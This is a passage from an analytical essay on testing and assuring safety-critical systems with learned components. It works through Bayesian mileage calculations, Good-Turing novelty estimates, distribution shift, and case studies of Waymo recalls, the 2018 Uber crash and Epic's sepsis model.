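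The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as results arrive. A tester who starts with all rates equally plausible, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of

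*t* / (*t* + *s*)

of running for another *s* hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. To be 95 per cent sure of a clean period, the tester needs to have seen one 19 times as long.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety integrity level. But another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

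### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually have some opinion about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation can take account of what they already know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) did this for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their method, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, because few people could justify a probability for every possible death rate. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, so it assigns the other 10 per cent to the possibility that the car is slightly worse than a human driver.

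Let *h* be the human death rate per mile and *g* the designers' goal, one hundredth of *h*. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × e^((*h* − *g*) × *n*)

An assessor who starts at 90 per cent confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, means slightly more than doubling those odds, which takes 69 million miles of driving. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

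The formula also shows how little the shorter test contributes, since it raises confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent. Relying so heavily on the initial confidence is reasonable if it rests on good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A learned detector's held-out score would be a poor basis for it, since identically trained networks can have the same score and behave differently in other conditions.

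The method can also be stricter than ordinary statistics. No amount of driving without a death supports a claim that the death rate is lower than the designers' original goal, because the assessor stated no belief about such a claim. If one death occurs and the company wants to claim at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need 3.9 billion miles of driving even with the strong initial belief, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who began with all rates equally plausible.

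Bayesian methods make testing practical for less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues mention farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas. If the designers of such a vehicle need to show a failure rate of at most one per 1,000 miles, and start with similarly strong confidence, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough.

A company can also build confidence in stages, limiting its cars' exposure at first and expanding it as safe operation supports stronger predictions. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe work by Bishop and colleagues on this approach in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. People on the road during the early stages still bear whatever risk the company has not yet ruled out.

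### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the test inputs represent those the system will meet in use. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 2 per cent of them, or 5.5 million, at night in rain. Those 5.5 million miles support only an upper bound of 55 deaths per 100 million miles in such conditions, 50 times the human average. If the company moves its cars to a rainier city, the overall figure no longer applies. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each driving situation. This reveals gaps in the testing, but each estimate then rests on less evidence.

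The trials also have to be independent. Thirty consecutive video frames of one man in a wheelchair are closer to one trial than to thirty. If *n* images come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, their value is roughly that of

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent images. With 300 images, ten for each of 30 people, and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 55. A clean result would then support a miss rate below 5.5 per cent, not 1 per cent.

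Someone also has to recognise and record the failures. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can veto a self-driving car's planned move. In 50,000 decisions, it makes four mistakes, two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between them, though the failures to intervene may be much more dangerous. They found that such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. It is also not always clear what counts as a failure. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, an analyst has to work out what would have happened without the braking to decide whether it was needed.

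### The miles driven before an update

The calculations also assume that the system does not change during the test, but developers often retrain detectors, and a retrained detector may follow a different rule.

An engineer can often read a change to conventional code and work out which functions it could affect, but retraining may alter nearly all of a detector's parameters. The team can easily rerun its stored test images. It can't do the same with road miles, because a car that brakes at different moments changes what other road users do next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

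Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the earlier miles are still worth. Version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then releases version B. The miles that B needs depend on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than A:

| Confidence that version B is no worse than A | Further miles needed without a death |
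|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what version A needed. The assessor started with strong independent reasons to trust A, but trusts B only because it resembles A. If there is a 20 per cent chance that B is worse, driving A further will not reduce that chance. An assessor with equally strong direct reasons to trust B would do better to assess B from scratch.

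Old evidence can lose much of its value even after a favourable change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) show this in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* by keeping the car fixed and changing the season. In their example, adverse scenarios fall from 14 per cent of the total in winter to 9 per cent in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They name retraining as another change that makes earlier evidence less relevant, but leave software updates to future work.

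When testing reveals a fault, developers can therefore keep their evidence only by leaving the detector unchanged, which also leaves a known hazard. Retraining it probably makes the car safer, but they then know less about how safe it is. Most would rightly retrain, but they shouldn't present the old version's test miles as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant if an unchanged conventional subsystem prevents most accidents, though retraining can still change the mistakes that subsystem has to catch.

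### Known and unknown hazards

A bound on the failure rate says nothing about what the remaining failures will be. ISO 21448, which covers hazards in cars with no broken parts, addresses this by dividing scenarios into four areas:

| | Developers know the scenario | Developers don't know the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles it safely | Area 1: someone walks over a crossing in daylight | Area 4: someone crosses carrying a kayak, and the detector would find them |
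| The system behaves hazardously | Area 2: low sun behind a pedestrian makes the detector miss them | Area 3: someone crosses in a carnival costume, and the detector would miss them |

Developers have to make Areas 2 and 3 acceptably small. They can test and fix a scenario in Area 2, or exclude it from the operational design domain. Before they can do either for a scenario in Area 3, they have to discover it. Ordinary driving helps, but Li and colleagues point out that it covers rare, complex incidents poorly. Staged tests are more efficient, but they cover only scenarios that people have thought of.

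Nobody can list the contents of Area 3, but a team can estimate how often its cars will meet something new. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking. It estimates

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

Suppose a fleet's engineers log 400 unusual events, such as a loose horse, a mattress falling from a van or a pedestrian in a costume. They sort the events into types and find that 60 types occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is then 60/400, or 15 per cent.

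We can see why this works by removing one of the 400 events at random. Its type is missing from the other 399 if it was the only event of that type, which is true of 60 of the 400. So if the removed event had arrived last, it would have had a 15 per cent chance of being new. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being new, because it follows 400 events instead of 399.

The estimate bears on premise 4, that use brings untested inputs often enough to matter. If the cars meet an unusual event every 10,000 miles, they will at first meet a new type about every 67,000 miles. One private car might take five years or more to drive that far. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would meet about three new types daily. Many of these would be harmless and belong to Area 4, so the estimate is not an accident rate.

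Its other limits are easy to overlook:

- The answer depends on how people sort the events. If the engineers merged “child on a scooter” with “adult on a scooter”, and made similar mergers elsewhere, the 60 single types might become 20 and the estimate would fall to 5 per cent.
- It covers only events that somebody noticed. If the detector ignores a person lying on the verge and nothing happens, there may be no entry in the log.
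- It assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the others, so it doesn't carry over to a new city or season.
- It applies to the near future. From 400 events, nobody can predict reliably how many new types will turn up in the next 40,000.

### A long tail of surprises

Koopman's heavy-tail argument, from his 2018 talk *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, explains why the last of these limits matters. Hazards have a heavy tail when a large share of the total risk comes from a great many types that are each very rare. Two hypothetical cars show the difference a heavy tail makes. Both meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and their developers fix every type of surprise they see.

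The first car has ten types of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 30 million miles the developers have probably seen nine or all ten of them. If their fixes work, they have removed about 95 per cent of the risk.

The second car has 100,000 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 30 million miles the developers have also seen about 30 surprises, nearly all of different types. Fixing all of them removes 0.03 per cent of the risk.

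Koopman concludes that if surprises on real roads have a heavy tail, repeatedly driving the cars and fixing their failures may never make them safe enough. A car would also have to recognise when it meets something unfamiliar and respond safely, perhaps by slowing down. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly argues that it is unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before deployment.

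Good and Turing's estimate can help distinguish the two cars. If the developers log the surprises without fixing anything, then after 30 million miles the first car should have one or two types of surprise that occurred only once among about 30 events, which gives an estimate of around 5 per cent. For the second car, the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. A company whose estimate stays high as its mileage grows has good reason to suspect a heavy tail. A low estimate gives limited reassurance, because a few common, harmless types can dominate the log while the dangerous ones are too rare to appear.

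The second car is an extreme case because each type is unrelated to the rest. A detector that learns from people in chicken costumes may also do better with people in bear costumes, so one fix may remove many types. How far fixes generalise has to be measured, and the experiments on shortcuts are a reason for caution.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, too few to compare injury rates. By the end of January 2025, cars from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

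Kusano and colleagues (2025) analysed those miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took their human figures from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, then adjusted them for the streets its cars use and for injuries that people don't report. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later published figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, with similar reductions.

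Kusano and his co-authors worked for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The paper went through peer review, and American companies have to report many such crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check part of the data. The human crash rate involves more judgement, because the researchers raised it to account for unreported injuries. A different estimate of underreporting would change the size of the benefit but probably wouldn't reverse it.

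Another objection is that some human drivers are in old cars without modern safety equipment. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims, which avoid the gaps in police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

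The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers nationally in 2013 would have about a one in four chance of covering 127 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths would not show that the cars are less deadly. Waymo also updated its software repeatedly during these miles, so the figures are an average over many versions, and the newest version may be better or worse.

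Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars, or about Waymo's cars in places unlike those where they have driven.

### Few crashes and the wrong rule

A fleet can have very few crashes and still violate its designers' intent. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of which would injure a wheelchair user. A robotaxi fleet covers the same distance and causes ten, five of which injure wheelchair users. The fleet has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes overall but is five times as dangerous to people in wheelchairs. No designer would want that, and it could go unnoticed for years if nobody counts those crashes separately.

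A car can also avoid a crash despite doing something its designers wanted to rule out. If it fails to detect a child on a crossing and the child jumps back, the crash statistics don't change. Robotaxi companies have recalled software over faults that injured nobody. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* would count such faults against a car's safety even if its crash rate is excellent, because it defines safety as meeting externally imposed constraints as well as mitigating hazards. The paper also proposes that those constraints cover who has to find the level of safety acceptable.

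Others hold that the rate matters more. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If a human driver hits someone whom a robotaxi would have spared, the victim gains nothing from the driver's mistake being easier to understand. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are almost perfect. Waiting led to more deaths in most of the futures they modelled. On this view, if a car causes far fewer injuries than human drivers do, it would be wrong to keep it off the road because nobody can state the rule it follows.

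This is a strong argument about whether to replace human drivers, at least where a fleet has driven far enough for people to measure its injury rate. It helps less with a new system, which has no measured rate yet, or a retrained one, whose rate may have changed. A low average also doesn't show whether the car will stop for someone in a wheelchair. A regulator could reasonably let the fleet keep driving because of its injury rate and still require the company to find and fix the fault that endangers wheelchair users.

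## Why deployment reveals hazards that testers did not anticipate

On the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would. But the company has recalled its software because cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction. These faults appeared on public roads, after the software had passed whatever tests Waymo ran before release. Testers can miss such hazards for several reasons.

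### Half a million miles and 4,000 cars

The simplest mechanism is exposure: a fleet in service meets rare events that the test programme was too short to include. Suppose that a ladder falls off a lorry in front of a car once in every million miles, on average. If these events are independent, the chance of meeting none in *m* million miles is

e^(−*m*)

In a test of 500,000 miles, the expected number of falling ladders, *m*, is 0.5, so there is a 61 per cent chance that the testers will see none. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, covers 800,000 miles daily and will meet about four ladders every five days.

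A fleet can meet hazards that the test missed even if the roads have not changed. Testers can easily imagine one rare hazard, such as a falling ladder. But if there are 100 unrelated hazards, each with about a 39% chance of appearing in the test, the test will miss about 61 of them. The fleet will meet about 55 of the 100 on its first day, because it drives more that day than the test did in total.

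The size of the fleet also affects how often a hazard recurs before engineers can deal with it. In 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix eight weeks after the first known school-bus event of the kind that later led to a recall. In eight weeks, a fleet of 4,000 cars would encounter about 45 falling ladders, while a fleet of 40 would probably encounter none. This is a good reason to expand slowly, but slow expansion also delays discovery, since the fleet of 40 would take about four months, on average, to encounter its first ladder.

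When NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), its file listed a single incident, from a media report. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### New things that look familiar

Some hazards are missing from every test plan because they don't exist yet or the developers have never come across them. The National Academies committee describes many settings for safety-critical systems as open worlds, where a system will encounter new kinds of vehicle, object or disease even inside its operational design domain. The committee therefore wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Engineers would then collect examples of whatever was new,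 retrain the component and change how the system responds.

One common kind of novelty detector measures distance. A trained network turns each image *x* into a list of numbers, *φ*(*x*), which summarises the features it has learned to pick out. The novelty score is the distance from that list to the nearest one produced by a training image:

novelty(*x*) = smallest distance between *φ*(*x*) and *φ*(*t*), over all training images *t*

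The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

This works only if *φ* captures what makes something new, but training gives a network only the features its task requires. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) mentions the Onewheel, an electric board with a single large wheel. Suppose a pedestrian detector recognises people by their heads and shoulders. A woman riding a Onewheel would get a low novelty score because her head and shoulders look ordinary. The car may then predict that she will move at walking pace when she is travelling at 25 kilometres an hour.

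In an experiment that Dietterich describes, researchers trained a network on six kinds of object, then gave it images of four other kinds. The network summarised each image in 384 numbers, and training had moved the familiar images away from the centre of the space defined by those numbers. Most of the new images stayed nearer the centre, and others landed among the familiar ones, so a detector that looked for new things at the outer edge would have missed them. Dietterich thinks that networks trained on much larger and more varied collections have brought major improvements, but that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

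Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Testers can keep some kinds of object out of training and count how many the detector flags. A score of 95 out of 100 is a fair estimate of its performance on future novelties only if the 100 are representative of whatever turns up later. The National Academies committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment, or the assumptions behind detecting when a car has left its operational design domain. The committee also points out that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, because a team that has examples of something new will usually want to train on them.

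The finding is hard to dispute, because nobody can sample things that have yet to appear. Novelty detectors are still useful. One that catches half of all novelties gives the car a chance to slow down for that half, and after release, engineers can search the recordings for those it missed. But a detector can't be relied on to make up for incomplete testing, because its own test results depend on the same guess about what the car will meet.

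A detector meant to flag unfamiliar objects can also flag familiar ones by mistake. If it does this for 1 in 1,000 familiar objects and a car passes 5,000 of them a day, the car will slow down needlessly about five times a day. A developer who raises the detector's threshold to reduce these false alarms will also make it miss more objects that really are new.

### The same detector in a rainier city

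Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training and testing and those met in use. It need not involve anything new, because a change in how often familiar situations occur is enough. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 2 per cent in heavy rain. In a city where 5 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, its overall miss rate is

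0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 per cent

In a city where 40 per cent of them do, the rate is 0.86 per cent, more than four times as high, although the detector hasn't changed.

A team that has scored heavy rain separately can do this calculation before it launches in the second city. It gets no such warning if the miss rate in rain also differs there, perhaps because brighter shop signs reflect off the wet road. Other shifts arise because the training data left out part of the operational design domain or came from a simulator.

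The National Academies committee notes that distribution shift is a frequent problem in medicine, where developers may train an imaging system at a university hospital and sell it to hospitals with very different patients. A well-known case of a medical model doing worse in use is the software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia networks, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts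 for 18 per cent of all patients.

The gap may come partly from differences between patients and partly from different definitions of sepsis. Different definitions are a disagreement about what the model should detect rather than a shift in the data. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before relying on it. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that relied on the published figures would have expected a much better warning system than it got.

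### People respond to the car

A street recording made before robotaxis existed shows how people behave around human drivers. Once robotaxis are common, pedestrians may learn that these cars always stop for them, and more may then step out without looking, at shorter distances than in the recordings. The release would then have caused the distribution shift, so no earlier recording could have included the new behaviour. Actors on a test track are a poor substitute for real pedestrians because they know what the test is for.

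People's reactions can also hide a hazard. If a pedestrian jumps clear of a car, the near miss does not appear in crash statistics. Dietterich points out that the car's own log may not show it either, because the car kept its required distance of two metres. He proposes using causal models to estimate how close the car would have come if the pedestrian had not moved, but he offers this as a thesis topic, so carmakers could hardly rely on it yet.

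### Seven cars in one day

Human drivers differ from one another, whereas the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software. Suppose roadworkers set out cones in a way that misleads about 1 in 100 human drivers into entering a closed lane. If the same layout misleads one robotaxi, it may mislead most of the others that pass. Over many sites, the two groups might make equally many mistakes, but the robotaxis' mistakes would be concentrated at fewer sites.

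The events behind Waymo's freeway recall came in such clusters. Waymo described them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the defect report it filed with NHTSA. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and this happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Evidently the first remedy had not covered whatever caused the May events.

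Waymo said that in the May events the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A failure to recognise the zone would suggest a problem in a learned component, since developers normally train the software that interprets camera images. A misplaced priority could come from either a learned component or conventional code. The form doesn't specify which kind was responsible.

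A shared error is at least easier to repair. Waymo installed new software in every affected car between 16 and 29 June, and retraining several thousand human drivers would take longer. But an update can spread a new fault through the fleet just as quickly.

### The blind spot that designers and testers share

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path.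 The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks. The perception system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and conventional design decisions turned that error into a failure to predict her path. Someone who based tests on that design would have had little reason to include a pedestrian crossing mid-block, even though people often do this in cities.

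### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

All 50 American states require vehicles to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and encountered a bus showing these signals. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October.

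The school district in Austin, Texas, had collected its own cases and sent Waymo a letter describing 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

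Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars have long had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Because of the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

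Both behaviours are sensible on their own, which suggests how tests could have missed the conflict between them. A test of stopping for school buses might end once the car has stopped, and a test of giving way to buses would check that the car moves aside. To expose the fault, testers would have had to use the new prediction software and keep the bus waiting long enough for the car to switch from stopping to giving way. Waymo hasn't published which tests it ran on the August release, so testers may have done this without the fault appearing.

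Waymo noticed in October that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and its engineers traced the cause. After validation that it called successful, the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars no longer prioritize avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that he believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

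The August release may not explain every earlier case. Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first happened in May, something else must have caused it.

### After the fix

The violations continued. The Austin district counted its 20th citation on 1 December and had documented 23 incidents by late January (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB then opened its own investigation.

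The best-documented later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

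The car hedged against uncertainty, much as the National Academies committee recommends, by asking a person for help when it was unsure. The safeguard failed because the person gave a wrong answer. The November fix dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, so it could have worked as intended without preventing a wrong answer from causing the same violation. Testing the software alone would not have found this problem either, because the person answering was part of the system.

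Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman had already judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The agency will also try to determine what caused the incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle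 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because that share also depends on how long each period lasted. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten stopped school buses a month in the two months before the fix and three a month in the nine school months after it. Then 27 of the 47 incidents, or 57 per cent, would have come after a fix that cut the monthly rate by 70 per cent. A growing fleet would push the share up further. To judge the fix, an analyst needs the number of incidents and the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out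 that NHTSA marked its total counts as confidential.

Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it appears. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. The first event in Waymo's chronology, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, and officials told a local broadcaster that human drivers committed the vast majority, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, five of them with human drivers. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would again have to use the rate per encounter. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on human drivers before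 it decided on the recall. Even if Waymo's cars passed stopped buses at a lower rate than human drivers, they would still not be doing what their designers intended when they did so.

The public record also does not show whether machine learning was to blame. Developers commonly use learned models to predict other road users' behaviour, and the National Academies committee lists such predictors among learned components. But Waymo's filing mentions only changes to the prediction "method", and ordinary code may have set the priority given to clearing the way. The case is strong evidence that an update can break a behaviour that used to work, whichever technique Waymo's engineers used, but weak evidence about learned functions in particular.

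### Three kinds of surprise

When a hazard appears after release, its developers may have failed at different points:

- In an *unmet requirement*, the designers knew what the system should do in a situation, and it did something else.
- In an *untested situation*, a reasonable person could have foreseen the circumstances, but nobody included them in the requirements or the tests.
- In an *unforeseen situation*, nobody could reasonably have been expected to think of the circumstances beforehand.

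Testers need better tests to catch an unmet requirement that is already on their list. To cover untested situations, they need a longer list, which an independent team may be able to supply. The only protection against unforeseen situations is a system that responds cautiously to what it doesn't recognise, together with engineers who learn quickly from what happens.

The remaining recall, over flooded roads, is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described an empty car that met a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, so the failure was in its response. The failure was an unmet requirement if Waymo had a written requirement to stop for deep water, or an untested situation if the designers had only considered floods on slower roads.

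| Case | Most likely kind of surprise | Whether a learned component was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, 2025 | Unmet requirement | Not public. Waymo blamed a change in how its cars predict others' behaviour |
| School bus and remote assistant, January 2026 | Unmet requirement | The immediate error was the assistant's, but the car had been unsure about the bus |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Unmet requirement or untested situation | Possibly, if the cars failed to recognise the construction zone |
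| Flooded road, 2026 | Unmet requirement or untested situation | Not public. The car did detect the water |
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Untested situation | In part at most. The operator's inattention and conventional design decisions also contributed |
| Sepsis model, 2021 | Unmet requirement | Yes, since the product is a model fitted to patient data |

Everyone involved in these cases knew that school buses stop, roads flood and people cross where they shouldn't, so none of the situations was clearly unforeseen. The cases therefore count against the view that rare, bizarre events are the chief problem. They suggest that developers could prevent many of the failures that occur after release by working harder on situations they can already name.

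Testers can be familiar with a situation and still not anticipate what will cause a failure in it. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, but may never have imagined that better predictions would make a car try to avoid blocking one. Combinations of features are much harder to list than situations on the road. For a tester, however, the remedy is much the same, because a long enough test with a stopped bus could expose the fault even if nobody had guessed its cause.

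Another reply is that strange events are hard to recognise in the records. An official who receives a complaint about a car's behaviour near a school bus knows which rule the car broke and can look for more cases. But a single odd incident with a Onewheel may be logged only as an unexplained swerve.

These cases give some support to premise 4, that systems in use receive untested inputs often enough to matter. The support is limited because Waymo has not published its tests, and some of these inputs may have been in the test plan. If they were, the tests were too few or too short, or the testers misjudged the results.

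The three Waymo recalls also differ in how long the fault may have existed. The school-bus recall begins with one software release in August 2025, while the flooding and freeway recalls list production dates back to March 2022. If those older faults were present throughout, an update didn't cause them, and the cars hadn't often met the conditions that exposed them.

Waymo's interim remedy for flooding used weather controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, without changing how the cars drive. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is quick because nobody has to retrain or retest a component, but it depends on predicting floods well enough to keep the cars out of them.

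### Which failures become public

Failures are reported selectively, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often systems fail. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. In a city without such cameras, the same robotaxis could commit the same violations with hardly any official record. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report, and journalists are more likely to film a robotaxi beside a school bus than one that brakes late for a cyclist on an empty road.

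The number of recalls also depends on how carefully a company searches its own logs. Waymo's monitoring found an event that nobody had reported, and that event became part of a recall. A competitor that searched less carefully might have fewer recalls despite having more faults.

A dramatic incident may not reveal a design fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than six before it hit the child (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, 2026). Designers already know that parked cars can hide children. Investigators have to establish whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time or did as well as any car could have, because the collision alone doesn't show which.

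*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This timing suggests that ordinary use soon exposed faults that the evidence for authorisation had not revealed. But a sensor or a conventional program can also cause such a device to fail, and the category "diagnostic or measurement error" doesn't separate these failures from those of the learned model. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or their users may not have noticed the mistakes. A doctor who trusts a scan reader that misses a tumour may find out only months later, if at all, and may then have no reason to report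 the software.

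## Checking safety requirements written separately from the training data

Designers can write down what matters most for safety, without consulting the training data, and check the system against that. This helps even if premise 2 of the case against relying on tests is true and no statement of intent for a learned function is complete. What they write might be a requirement for the detector, a limit on the whole car's behaviour, or a property that someone can prove mathematically. Large AI models can now help draft these.

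### From a crossing to five pixels

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to derive requirements for a learned component from the safety requirements of the system around it. One of their running examples is a pedestrian detector:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement for the component | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position |
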